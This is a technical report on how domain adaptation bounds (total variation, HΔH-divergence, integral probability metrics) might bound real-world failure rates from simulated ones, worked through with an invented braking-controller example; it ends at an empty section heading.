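# Domain adaptation bounds on real-world failure rates from simulated ones

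## What a simulated failure rate measures and how it could bound the real one

Domain adaptation is a field of machine learning that studies models trained in one setting and used in another, such as a spam filter trained on one person's mail and used to sort a stranger's. Researchers call the training setting the source and the setting where the model is used the target. The field has produced a family of inequalities in which the error rate in the target is at most the error rate in the source plus a term for how much the two settings differ.

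If the source is a simulator and the target is the real world, such an inequality seems to give an upper limit on how often a machine will fail in use, based on how often it fails in simulation. The simulated failure rate, p_sim, is the probability that a run drawn from the simulator ends in failure. The real failure rate, p_real, is the same probability for runs of the deployed system in the world. Engineers can estimate p_sim about as precisely as they like, but they need to know p_real.

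Real tests are expensive. Reeb, Patel and colleagues (2022), in the Bosch paper *Validation of Composite Systems by Discrepancy Propagation*, estimate that guaranteeing a failure rate below one in a million takes roughly a million real runs, and a failed test can lead to another round of design and testing. Most studies of robot arms report success rates from only 20 to 40 real trials, according to Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*. The same paper cites growing evidence that simulated and real performance correlate well across many tasks, and that simulators often rank control policies in the right order. A correct ranking helps in choosing between policies but doesn't determine their real failure rates, because a simulator in which every policy failed half as often as in reality would still rank them correctly.

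### Failure as a loss of 0 or 1

Domain adaptation measures error with a loss function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so its average is the error rate. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, give the standard set-up. The source and the target are two probability distributions over pairs (x, y), where x is an input such as an image and y is its correct label. The analyst has labelled examples from the source but only unlabelled ones from the target. A simulator fits this set-up well when the system under study is a perception network, the part of a vehicle that recognises what its cameras see. Rendered images are labelled automatically, while a real car's cameras produce plenty of unlabelled images. In this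 case, a failure is a wrong answer on a single image.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, treat a rollout, one run of a controller from start to finish, as a single sample. They set a cost J to 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds, however many steps it took, and they regard the simulator as an "elaborate random number generator" for J. The average of J is the failure probability, so the zero-one loss applies to whole runs without modification.

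The per-image error rate and the per-run failure rate are hard to convert into each other. A controller that makes 300 decisions in a run may misread one image and recover on the next. Its braking also affects what the camera sees afterwards, so 300 images from one run are not independent samples. A crude upper bound on the per-run rate is still possible. If the chance that a given step causes a failure is at most ε at every step, the chance for the run is at most 300ε. Guaranteeing a limit of 10⁻⁴ per run this way requires ε to be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ or less. Below, p_sim and p_real are per-run rates unless marked as per-image.

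### A braking controller

This report uses the same invented example for every family of bounds. A car approaches an obstacle, a controller decides 300 times how hard to brake, and the run ends with the car either stopped or in a collision.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 1,000,000 |
| Collisions in simulation | 10 |
| Simulated runs that end with a gap of 0.5 m or less (the 10 collisions included) | 60 |
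| Real runs on a test track | 1,000 |
| Collisions in real runs | 0 |
| Control steps per run | 300 |
| Required real failure rate | at most 10⁻⁴ per run |

The required p_real of 10⁻⁴ is realistic. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 0.67 crashes with any injury per million miles, over 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas is 3.77. If a car met the situation in the example once every 150 miles, a p_real of 10⁻⁴ would mean about 0.67 collisions per million miles.

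### What more simulated runs can and cannot do

Ten collisions in a million runs suggest a p_sim of 10⁻⁵, but another million runs might have produced six collisions or fifteen. The exact binomial bound, which statisticians name after Clopper and Pearson, allows for this. Suppose n independent runs contain k failures, and the analyst accepts a chance δ of being wrong. The upper bound is the largest failure probability q at which k or fewer failures in n runs would still have a chance of at least δ:

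upper bound = max { q : P(at most k failures in n runs, given q) ≥ δ }

Vincent and colleagues prove a bound of this form for rollouts. It assumes that the runs are independent and come from one distribution, and it requires no knowledge of how the robot or the simulator works. For the braking controller, k = 10, n = 1,000,000 and δ = 0.05 give an upper bound on p_sim of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵, at 95% confidence.

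When none of n runs fails, the upper bound q comes from setting the chance of n clean runs, (1 − q)ⁿ, equal to 0.05. This gives q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very nearly 3/n because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. By this "rule of three", n runs without a failure support an upper bound of about 3/n at 95% confidence. The 1,000 real runs of the braking controller therefore give p_real ≤ 3 × 10⁻³, thirty times the requirement. Reaching 10⁻⁴ without simulation would take about 30,000 clean real runs. Thirty flawless trials of a robot arm give an upper bound of nearly 10%. A million clean runs, Bosch's figure for a rate of one in a million, support that claim at only 63% confidence, and 95% takes three million.

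The rule works for miles as well as runs. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives an estimated 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that, a fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death. That is about the total distance Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver.

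Running more simulations reduces only the sampling error of p_sim. If engineers simulate a billion braking runs and collisions keep occurring at the same rate, the upper bound falls from 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.02 × 10⁻⁵. With still more runs, the bound approaches p_sim, and it would do so in the same way even if the simulator modelled the brakes of a different car.

Vincent and colleagues first assume that the simulator exactly represents the random behaviour the robot will meet in use, and they add that this never quite holds in practice. They also tested their bounds on simulated robots, using a four-legged walker for the failure bound and counting a failure whenever its body left a normal range of heights. They drew 1,000 batches of 100 rollouts, computed a bound from each batch with an accepted error rate of 20%, and found that the bounds held at least as often as the theorem requires.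 Because the comparison took place inside the simulator, it confirms the statistics but doesn't test the gap between the simulator and the real world.

If engineers simulate 20 controllers and keep the one with the cleanest record, luck will have helped the winner, and Vincent and colleagues show that the bound then needs a correction. The simplest is to divide δ by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates and no failures in the chosen controller's n runs, this raises the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 6/n.

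### How a simulator can differ from the world

A simulator can err in the situations it generates or in the outcomes it produces for them. Let x stand for the conditions at the start of a run (speed, distance, road surface, light, type of obstacle) and y for the outcome.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of x differs between simulation and reality, but the same x leads to the same distribution of outcomes. For instance, 2% of the simulated roads might be wet and 10% of the real ones, while the simulated car brakes just as the real one does on any given road. Under concept shift, the same x leads to different outcomes. Suppose the simulated brakes respond at once and the real ones take a tenth of a second to build up pressure. At 50 km/h the car covers 1.4 m in that time, so from the same starting conditions, a car that stops half a metre short of an obstacle in simulation hits it on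 the road. Reeb and colleagues call the two problems data-shift and model misfit, and they try to account for both in their method.

Both kinds of shift can also occur in single images. Rendering pedestrians in the wrong light is covariate shift, since the correct label is still "pedestrian". It is concept shift if the simulator labels a figure almost completely hidden behind a van as a pedestrian and the people who label real images do not.

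Whether a mismatch between simulation and reality counts as covariate shift or concept shift can depend on which variables the analyst includes in x. Badithela and colleagues list lighting, object textures, contact physics and friction among the usual mismatches for robot arms. If x includes surface friction, a simulator with too few slippery surfaces produces covariate shift. If x leaves friction out, the same mismatch looks like concept shift, because runs with the same x can end differently in simulation and in reality.

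The distinction matters because covariate shift has a remedy. The density ratio w(x) is how many times likelier x is in the world than in the simulator. In the wet-road example it is 10/2 = 5 for wet roads and 90/98, or about 0.92, for dry ones. Under covariate shift, the real failure rate is the simulated one with each run weighted by its ratio:

p_real = average over simulated runs of w(x) · J

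Suppose, for this calculation only, that 8 of the 10 simulated collisions happened on wet roads and 2 on dry ones. The weighted count is 8 × 5 + 2 × 0.92, or about 41.8 in a million runs. This gives an estimate of 4.2 × 10⁻⁵ for p_real, which is about four times p_sim but still within the requirement. Separate 95% upper bounds for wet and dry roads, weighted in the same way, add up to about 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, which also meets the requirement, but with a joint confidence of 90% rather than 95%.

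The engineer does not know the ratio in advance but can estimate it. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 4* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, describes the usual method, which is to mix equal numbers of source and target inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an input a probability r of coming from the source, the estimated ratio for that input is 1/r − 1. A wet road with r = 1/6 gets a ratio of 5, which is correct.

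The lecture also names two weaknesses. If the simulator never produces a condition that occurs in the world, no weight can make up for the missing runs. If it produces the condition very rarely, the weights become enormous. For example, if 10 of the million simulated runs had snow and 1% of real ones do, each snowy run would get a weight of 1,000. A single collision among them would add 10⁻³ to the estimate, which is ten times the failure rate the requirement allows. If none of the ten runs had a collision, that would be only weak evidence that the real collision rate in snow is low.

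The assumption of covariate shift cannot be verified statistically, as Breitholtz and Johansson point out. In their setting the target data have no labels, so nothing in the data could reveal that the same input now has a different label. Real braking runs do come with outcomes, but a thousand runs without a collision contain almost no information about which conditions cause collisions. An engineer who relies on reweighting is therefore trusting the simulator's physics in the rare conditions where it matters most.

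### The total variation bound

One bound needs no assumption about the type of shift. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. "The run ends in failure" is an event. Writing F for it, and P_real and P_sim for the two distributions over complete runs, the proof takes one line:

p_real − p_sim = P_real(F) − P_sim(F) ≤ max over all events A of |P_real(A) − P_sim(A)| = TV

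Hence p_real ≤ p_sim + TV. The University of Pennsylvania lecture derives a similar bound for any bounded loss. It writes the target average as the source average plus the integral of the loss times the difference between the two densities, then replaces the loss with its maximum. Its "total variation" is the whole integral of the absolute difference, which is twice the quantity defined here. The smaller quantity is enough for a loss between 0 and 1, because only situations that are more likely in the real world than in the simulator can raise the failure rate, and these contribute exactly half of the integral.

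Without further knowledge, nobody can improve on this bound. Suppose a simulator has p_sim = 10⁻⁵ and its distance from the real world is 0.01. In the worst case, 1% of the probability moves from safe runs to collisions, and p_real is exactly 0.01001. To prove a tighter bound, an analyst has to rule out this case.

The braking controller's failure rate must not exceed 10⁻⁴, and p_sim could be as high as 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ after allowing for sampling error, so TV may be at most about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵. (A billion simulated runs would raise this limit only to 9.0 × 10⁻⁵.) The limit is very strict because it means that no event, whether or not it is related to collisions, may differ in frequency between simulator and world by more than about one run in 12,000. Roads are wet in 10% of real runs and 2% of simulated ones, and this difference alone makes TV at least 0.08, nearly a thousand times the limit. Reweighting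 for the same difference gave an estimated failure rate of only 4.2 × 10⁻⁵. The total variation bound is much looser because it allows for every extra wet run ending in a collision, while only 8 of the 20,000 wet runs in the simulator did.

Suppose a perfect judge sees the record of one run and must guess whether it came from the simulator or the road. With equal numbers of each, the judge is right with probability ½ + TV/2. At the allowed distance that is 50.004%, barely better than tossing a coin, which shows how strict the requirement is. If the record contains camera images, a good classifier would probably do far better than that on most present simulators, and TV would be close to 1. Recording less about each run lowers TV. If the record holds only "collision" or "no collision", TV is exactly |p_real − p_sim|, which may well be small enough, but nobody knows its value.

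### When a bound is usable

A bound of this type must meet three conditions to support a decision. It must be valid, meaning that it holds at its stated confidence under assumptions that are true of the system. It must be computable from available data, and it must be small enough for the decision. Breitholtz and Johansson similarly look for bounds that contain only terms the analyst can estimate and that are close to the true error, or at least not vacuous. A vacuous bound is true but uninformative, such as a failure probability of at most 1. Safety decisions need a higher standard, because a bound of 3 × 10⁻³ is far from vacuous but still of no use to someone who needs 10⁻⁴.

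The braking example contains a failure of each test. The simulated figure of 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ is easy to compute and comfortably small, but it is a valid bound on p_real only if the simulator is perfect. The track figure of 3 × 10⁻³ is computable and valid for the conditions on that track, but it is too large. The total variation bound is valid for any simulator, but Reeb and colleagues note that nobody can estimate total variation reliably from samples, and the bound would almost certainly be too large even if they could.

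Some recent methods avoid the problem because their validity depends only on real runs. Badithela and colleagues run a small number of trials both on the robot and in a matched simulation, and use the differences to correct the average of a much larger set of simulations. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) describes a procedure for replacing one controller with another in which a poor simulator increases the amount of real data needed but doesn't weaken the safety guarantee. Domain adaptation bounds are more ambitious, since they would rely mostly on the simulated rate. They need a discrepancy (any number that measures how far the simulated and real distributions differ) that can be estimated well from real data and is unaffected by differences that don't change whether the system fails. The oldest attempt at such a discrepancy restricts the events in the definition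 of total variation to those that a chosen class of classifiers can pick out.

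## Bounds based on a class of classifiers: H-divergence and the joint error

Total variation is hard to estimate and counts many irrelevant differences, so *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) replaces it with a divergence based only on the events that a chosen class of classifiers can define.

The theorem covers classifiers with two possible outputs, so it suits a perception network that classifies each image by whether a pedestrian is in view. Let H be a class of such classifiers, for instance all networks that share an architecture and differ only in their weights. For each h in H, err_sim(h) and err_real(h) are its error rates per image on rendered and real images.

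Any two members h and h′ disagree on some set of inputs. The HΔH-divergence, d, is twice the largest change, between simulator and world, in how often two members disagree:

d = 2 · max over h, h′ in H of |P_sim(h ≠ h′) − P_real(h ≠ h′)|

Disagreements matter because a network errs exactly where it disagrees with the correct labels. If some member of H labelled everything correctly in both settings, every network's set of errors would be a disagreement set, and err_real(h) could exceed err_sim(h) by at most d/2. Usually no member is perfect, so the theorem uses a stand-in for the correct labels: the classifier h* in H with the smallest sum of simulated and real error. That sum is the joint error, λ. The theorem is then:

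err_real(h) ≤ err_sim(h) + ½d + λ

### The proof

The proof uses a triangle inequality. If h is wrong on an input, then either h* is also wrong on it or h and h* disagree. The error rate of h is therefore at most the error rate of h* plus the rate at which the two disagree.

1. In the world, this gives err_real(h) ≤ err_real(h*) + P_real(h ≠ h*).
2. Both h and h* belong to H, so their rate of disagreement changes by at most ½d between the two settings: P_real(h ≠ h*) ≤ P_sim(h ≠ h*) + ½d.
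3. Wherever h and h* disagree in the simulator, at least one of them is wrong: P_sim(h ≠ h*) ≤ err_sim(h) + err_sim(h*).
4. Substituting the later lines into the first gives err_real(h) ≤ err_sim(h) + ½d + err_sim(h*) + err_real(h*), and the last two terms add up to λ.

Going through h* can loosen the bound even when the simulator is perfect. Suppose the best network in the class errs on 1% of images, and the engineer has found that network. The divergence is zero, but λ is 2%, so the theorem limits the real error to 3% when it is in fact 1%. The total variation bound would give 1% here. It has no λ because it compares complete records, including outcomes. The HΔH-divergence compares only inputs, so the theorem needs λ to account for the labels.

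### What the restriction to a class achieves

Half the HΔH-divergence never exceeds the total variation distance between the inputs, because it is a maximum over fewer events. Using fewer events also makes it possible to estimate from samples. Suppose the simulator is perfect and an engineer collects 1,000 images from each setting, with no image appearing in both samples. The event "this image is one of the 1,000 rendered ones" has a frequency of 100% in one sample and 0% in the other, although its true probability is the same in both settings. An estimate of total variation that takes the maximum over all events will therefore be 1, when the true distance is 0.

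A limited class doesn't contain an event made to measure for every possible sample. The usual measure of its flexibility is the VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis: the largest number of inputs to which members of the class can assign yes and no in every possible combination. For rules that answer yes below some cut-off on a single measured quantity, the VC dimension is 1. If a class has a finite VC dimension v, the frequencies of all its disagreement sets approach their true probabilities together as the samples grow. No labels are necessary, since whether two classifiers disagree on an image doesn't depend on the right answer. With m unlabelled inputs from each setting and an accepted chance δ of being wrong, the full theorem uses the divergence between the two samples and adds a sampling term:

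4 · √((2v · ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

This term is large. For a single cut-off (v = 1), 1,000 inputs from each setting and δ = 0.05, it is 0.55. Reducing it to 10⁻⁴ would take about 90 billion inputs from each setting. Some versions of the bound have smaller constants, but the error of such estimates generally shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon reviews of five kinds of product, using linear classifiers that judged from the words whether a review was favourable. The classifiers had a VC dimension of 1,601, and there were 5,000 to 6,000 unlabelled reviews of each kind. With 5,000 reviews, the sampling term would be about 9.7, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The researchers acknowledged that they had far too little data for meaningful numbers, and they dropped the term. They found that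 a rough estimate of the divergence correlated well with the loss from training on one kind of product and testing on another. The estimate was therefore useful for ranking pairs of products by this loss, much as some simulators correctly rank control policies, but it gave no usable limit on the error.

The choice of H also involves a trade-off. Adding classifiers to H can only increase the divergence, because the maximum covers more pairs, and can only reduce λ, because there are more candidates for h*. An engineer can always get a small divergence by choosing a very simple class, but that class may contain no classifier that works well in both settings.

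### Telling rendered images from real ones

To estimate the divergence in practice, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues train a classifier to tell simulated (source) inputs from real (target) ones, as in density ratio estimation. If this classifier is wrong on a fraction e of the images, averaged over the two settings, then its probability of answering "real" differs between them by 1 − 2e. At e = 50%, the classifier is guessing and the difference is zero.

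Suppose a separator errs on 1% of rendered images and 1% of real ones. It labels 99% of real images and 1% of rendered ones as real, a difference of 0.98. If the set of images it labels as real is one of the disagreement sets of H, half the divergence is at least 0.98. For a perception network that errs on 2% of rendered images, the bound on its error on real images is then at least 1, even before adding λ.

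The condition about disagreement sets is easy to meet. If H contains the classifier that always outputs no, then the set of inputs on which any member outputs yes is a disagreement set, because those are the inputs where it differs from the constant classifier. A separator with the same architecture as the perception network therefore qualifies. It might rely on sensor noise or the texture of asphalt, which may have no effect on how well the trained network finds pedestrians. The divergence is still 0.98, because it depends on the features that networks of this architecture could use, whether or not the trained network uses them.

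The estimate has a more serious problem when the separator does badly. The divergence is defined by the best possible separator, but training yields only the best one found. If the first separator has an error of 30%, half the divergence appears to be 0.4. A longer search might reach an error of 1% and raise the figure to 0.98. Any separator an engineer finds therefore gives a lower bound on the divergence, while the theorem requires an upper bound. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their own estimate. Finding the separator with the fewest errors is computationally hard in general, even for linear classifiers. Breitholtz and Johansson raise the same objection for neural networks, where the class is so rich that nobody can compute the maximum. A successful separator can show that a simulator is too unlike the world for the theorem to be useful, but a failure to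 separate the images doesn't show that the simulator is close enough.

### The joint error needs real labels

Even if an engineer could compute the divergence exactly and found it to be zero, the bound would still contain λ. This is the sum of h*'s error rates on simulated and real inputs, and measuring the second requires real labels. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues observe that anyone with enough labelled target data to estimate λ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on product reviews they treated λ as negligible, which was reasonable because words that express praise in a book review usually also express praise in a review of a frying pan. An engineer whose simulator may have the physics wrong has no comparable reason to treat λ as negligible.

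A small example shows how much error can be hidden in λ. A car travels at 50 km/h, and a classifier has to decide from the gap to an obstacle whether the car can still stop. The gap is uniformly distributed between 12 and 22 m in both the simulator and the real world. The car needs 14 m to stop with the simulated brakes and 20 m with the real ones. Let H contain every rule of the form "yes if the gap exceeds t". Training on simulated data produces the rule with t = 14.

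| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Simulated error of the rule | 0 |
| HΔH-divergence | 0 |
| Real error of the rule | 60% |
| Joint error λ | 60% |

The rule is wrong for every real gap between 14 and 20 m, which is 6 m of the 10 m range. Any cut-off in that interval has simulated and real errors that add up to 60%, and cut-offs outside it do worse, so λ is 0.6. The theorem therefore gives a bound of 0 + 0 + 0.6, which equals the real error and comes entirely from λ. Recording more real gaps would not change the bound, because the gaps have the same distribution in both settings. The brakes differ, and detecting that requires recording whether real cars stopped.

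*A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) defines domain adaptation as the case where the data distribution changes and the learning task stays the same. A simulator with the wrong brakes changes the task, which is concept shift, so it falls outside the setting that most of the theory covers. Every bound in the survey that relies on the HΔH-divergence or the related discrepancy distance contains a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

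Replacing λ with a direct measure of concept shift doesn't solve the problem. This would be the average difference between the simulator's label and the world's label for the same input. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that this average isn't well defined when the world produces inputs that the simulator never does, because the simulator assigns those inputs no label. Their alternative, which compares labels at neighbouring pairs of source and target inputs, stays well defined, but estimating it still requires labels from both settings.

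Attempts to reduce the divergence can also increase λ. A popular technique trains a network to compute internal features that no separator can use to tell source inputs from target inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match, the source error is small, and adaptation still fails. Features can match overall even when pedestrians in one setting have the same features as lamp posts in the other. The divergence between the features is then zero, but no classifier that uses only those features can be right in both settings, so λ is large.

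### The theorem applied to the braking controller

The theorem also covers whole runs. Let the input be the starting conditions of a run, with the label 1 for a collision and 0 for a safe stop. Consider the rule that predicts a safe stop every time. It is wrong exactly when a collision occurs, so its error rates are p_sim and p_real. H is then a class of rules that predict collisions from starting conditions, with this rule among them, and the theorem becomes:

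p_real ≤ p_sim + ½d + λ

The limit of 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ that applied to total variation now applies to the sum of ½d and λ. H cannot include the rule "collision whenever the road is wet", since the gap between 2% and 10% wet roads would make ½d at least 0.08. A class of rules that pick out only rare and dangerous starts, such as an obstacle appearing well inside the stopping distance, could have a much smaller divergence. Recordings of ordinary traffic would help to check this divergence because the check needs no outcomes, which is an advantage over total variation.

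But λ must also stay below 8.3 × 10⁻⁵, so some rule in the class would have to predict the outcomes of real runs with fewer than one mistake in 12,000. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about 36,000 real runs without a wrong prediction. That is more than the roughly 30,000 collision-free real runs that would establish the required failure rate directly, without a simulator.

The bound can also become circular. If collisions depend mainly on events that can't be predicted from the starting conditions, such as a brake line bursting halfway through the run, the best rule may be to predict a safe stop every time. That rule is then h*, λ equals p_sim + p_real, and the bound becomes p_real ≤ 2p_sim + ½d + p_real, which is true whatever p_real is.

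### The impossibility theorems

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that a method with only labelled source data and unlabelled target data cannot avoid λ or rely on an assumption such as covariate shift instead. The theorem above shows that a small divergence and a small λ are enough together, but the paper proves that covariate shift cannot replace either.

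An example with 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line, numbered from 0 to 1,999, shows why a small divergence and covariate shift are not enough. The simulator produces the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the world produces the even-numbered ones. H consists of rules that assign label 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. Any two such rules disagree on an unbroken stretch of the line, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one. Half the divergence is therefore 0.001, even though the simulator and the world share no points and their total variation distance is 1.

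In one possible world the even points all have label 0, and in another they all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both, because no input appears in both the simulator and the real world with different labels. The simulated data and the unlabelled real inputs are the same in both worlds, so a learning method cannot distinguish them. Any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to 1, so in one of them it is wrong at least half the time. The rule that always outputs 0 makes no errors in simulation but is wrong every time in the second world. There λ is 0.999, and the theorem's bound is 0 + 0.001 + 0.999 = 1.

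Ben-David, Luu and colleagues state their result for learning, but the same pair of worlds also rules out certifying a low error rate. A procedure that receives identical data in both worlds must give the same upper limit on the error rate in both. For that limit to hold in both, it must be at least as large as the larger of the two error rates, which is at least one half.

Camera images resemble this contrived-looking construction because a rendered image almost never matches a real one pixel for pixel. The assumption that the same input has the same label in both domains is therefore rarely tested. It becomes informative only with a further assumption, for example that similar images have the same label.

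A second construction shows that a small λ and covariate shift are not enough either. The simulator spreads its inputs evenly between 0 and 1, while real inputs all fall between 0.99 and 1. Simulated labels are 1 everywhere except between 0.97 and 0.99, where they are 0. With cut-off rules again, the best rule for the simulator answers 0 above 0.97, and its 1% error comes entirely from inputs above 0.99. If the real labels are 1, this rule is always wrong on real inputs, and reweighting the simulated data towards the real inputs makes it always right. If the real labels are 0, the rule is always right, and the same reweighting makes it always wrong. λ is at most 2% in both cases, and the available data cannot distinguish them. The second case as described involves concept shift, but the proof removes it by interleaving simulated and real points as before.

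In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner add very strong assumptions, including that a small class contains a perfect classifier for the target. Even then, the number of samples needed can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also describe settings where most of the samples can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled data are provably useful when the assumptions hold.

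### Later refinements

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extend the divergence to other measures of error. Their discrepancy distance is the largest change, between source and target, in the average loss of one member of the class measured against another. For the zero-one loss it equals half the HΔH-divergence. It also covers a network that estimates the distance to a pedestrian, where the loss might be the error in metres. Their bound for the target error is the sum of these terms:

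- the target error of the best classifier for the target, h*_real
- the rate at which h disagrees, on source inputs, with the best classifier for the source, h*_sim
- the discrepancy distance
- the rate at which h*_sim and h*_real disagree on source inputs

When the simulator is perfect and h is the best classifier in the class, this bound equals the true error, while the other equals three times the true error. In other cases this bound can be looser, and Ben-David, Luu and colleagues call the two incomparable. Like the other bound, this one can't be computed without real labels, which it needs for both terms that contain h*_real.

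Fixing h improves the bound further. The original divergence is a maximum over all pairs of classifiers, but an engineer who wants to certify one network already knows one classifier in the pair. The hypothesis-dependent discrepancy is the largest increase, from source to target, in how often that network disagrees with any one classifier in the class. It can be much smaller than the original divergence, and it can be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Some researchers take the maximum only over a subset of promising classifiers. Breitholtz and Johansson point out that such a subset is hard to find, and *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) notes that local discrepancies of this kind cannot be estimated in standard domain adaptation.

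A refinement from 2026 removes one of the remaining terms. A network trained on simulated data has a simulated error of at least opt, the lowest that any member of the class achieves, so the usual guarantee for a well-trained network is opt + λ + discrepancy. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, asks whether opt has to be there and shows that it doesn't. The key quantity is the shift multiaccuracy error of h:

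SMA(h) = max over f in H of [P_real(h ≠ f) − err_sim(f)]

If SMA(h) is small, h disagrees with each member f on real inputs at most slightly more often than f errs in the simulator. SMA(h) does not depend on real labels. The proof sets f = h*. The real error of h is at most err_real(h*) + P_real(h ≠ h*), and by the definition of SMA the second term is at most err_sim(h*) + SMA(h), so err_real(h) ≤ λ + SMA(h). Stavropoulos also shows that a known training method, which may produce a randomised classifier, can reduce SMA(h) to roughly the hypothesis-dependent discrepancy. This gives a guarantee of roughly λ + discrepancy, without the opt term.

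The table compares the bounds in two earlier cases: a perfect simulator with a class whose best classifier has 1% error, and the simulator with the wrong brakes.

| Bound | Perfect simulator | Wrong brakes | What requires real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-David and colleagues | 3% | 60% | λ |
| Mansour and colleagues | 1% | 60% | both terms with h*_real |
| Stavropoulos | 2% | 60% | λ |

The refinements tighten the bound when the simulator is good but don't help when its physics is wrong. Stavropoulos states that λ is unobservable and, in the worst case, unavoidable. The associated learning method may also abstain when the unlabelled inputs look too different, which is sensible for a certification procedure. But if the simulator models the brakes wrongly, the method would not abstain, because the inputs still match.

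Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues prove a second theorem for a classifier trained on a mixture of labelled source and target examples, with a weight α on the target error. In this bound, the term ½d + λ is multiplied by 2(1 − α), so it shrinks as more weight goes to the real data. For their review classifiers, where the combined gap between source and target is 0.715, they calculate that with more than 3,130 labelled target examples it is better to ignore the source data, however plentiful. By the same formula, a gap of 0.98 lowers that number to about 1,670.

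Roboticists who cite the theorem tend to use it for this kind of reasoning rather than to calculate a number. In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) study how to choose a published driving model for a vehicle whose cameras and computer are already fixed. They adopt the bound "as a structural analogy" to explain why local data can repair differences in appearance and road layout, and they note that λ absorbs concept shift. To choose a model, they check each candidate's sensor requirements and delay, rank the remaining candidates by benchmark score, and road-test the winner. One model they fine-tuned on local data had a smaller error on held-out recordings, but it drifted to the right on both road trips until the safety driver took over, and they withheld it.

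## Integral probability metrics and the choice of test functions

An integral probability metric (IPM) can compare complete records of runs, outcomes included, so a bound that uses one avoids the joint error λ of the classifier-based bounds. The analyst chooses a class G of test functions, each of which assigns a number to every possible record. Let E_real[g] and E_sim[g] be the averages of a test function g over real and simulated runs. The metric is the largest difference between these averages within the class:

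d = max over g in G of |E_real[g] − E_sim[g]|

*Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) describes d as the largest difference between the two distributions that can be detected with functions from the class. Several common discrepancies are IPMs that differ only in their test functions. Most of the examples in this table come from the review *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016).

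| Test functions | Resulting metric |
|---|---|
| All functions with values between 0 and 1 | Total variation distance |
| Indicators of the sets where two classifiers in H disagree | Half the HΔH-divergence |
| Indicators of "the cost is at most x", for every x | Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance |
| Functions with a slope of at most 1 | Wasserstein distance |
| Smooth functions defined by a kernel, up to a fixed size | Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) |

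### From test functions to a failure rate

Let F be the failure indicator, which is the zero-one loss of a whole run. If F belongs to G, its real and simulated averages differ by at most d, so p_real ≤ p_sim + d.

If F does not belong to G, the analyst needs a function h that is at least as large as F on every possible record. It must have the form h = a + b·g, where a is a constant, b is a positive number and g belongs to G. The constant has the same average in both settings, so the averages of h differ by at most b·d. This gives the general IPM bound:

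p_real = E_real[F] ≤ E_real[h] ≤ E_sim[h] + b·d

Using h instead of F has two drawbacks. E_sim[h] is larger than p_sim, because h counts some safe runs as partial failures, and b may be large.

Zhu, Diehl and colleagues (2020) prove in *Kernel Distributionally Robust Optimization* that, with the best choice of h, E_sim[h] + b·d equals the highest failure rate of any distribution within distance d of the simulator, provided that borderline runs count as failures. They also show why h must lie above F everywhere, not only at the sampled records. In their counterexample, the data consist of a single point where the loss is zero. Checking the condition only at that point gives a worst-case loss of 0, but a distribution within the allowed distance has an average loss of ½.

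According to the University of Pennsylvania lecture on distribution shift, IPM bounds, unlike reweighting, can compare distributions that don't overlap, but they require an assumption about the loss. For a failure rate, the assumption is that a suitable h exists.

### The dilemma

If G contains only F, then d is exactly |p_real − p_sim|. The bound is then as tight as possible, but nobody can evaluate it without knowing p_real. If G contains every function with values between 0 and 1, then d is the total variation distance, which is at least 0.08 for the braking controller because of the wet roads alone.

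Making the class G smaller reduces d but can leave h far above F. Suppose G contains only multiples of the final gap between car and obstacle. If real and simulated cars both stop 5 m short on average, then d is zero, but the real gaps could vary far more and include many collisions. Zhu and colleagues give a similar example in which linear test functions cannot distinguish two bell curves with the same mean and different widths. In the extreme case where G contains only the zero function, d is always zero, but the smallest possible h is the constant 1, so the bound is vacuous.

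According to the review of kernel methods, a class should be rich enough that d is zero only when the two distributions are identical, but a richer class makes d harder to estimate. For a failure bound, d can be zero even when the distributions differ, but the class must contain a function close to F, and its other members must have almost the same average in the simulator and the world. Choosing such a class requires knowing which differences are harmless, which engineers have to learn from outside the theory.

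### Smooth functions and the jump from 0 to 1

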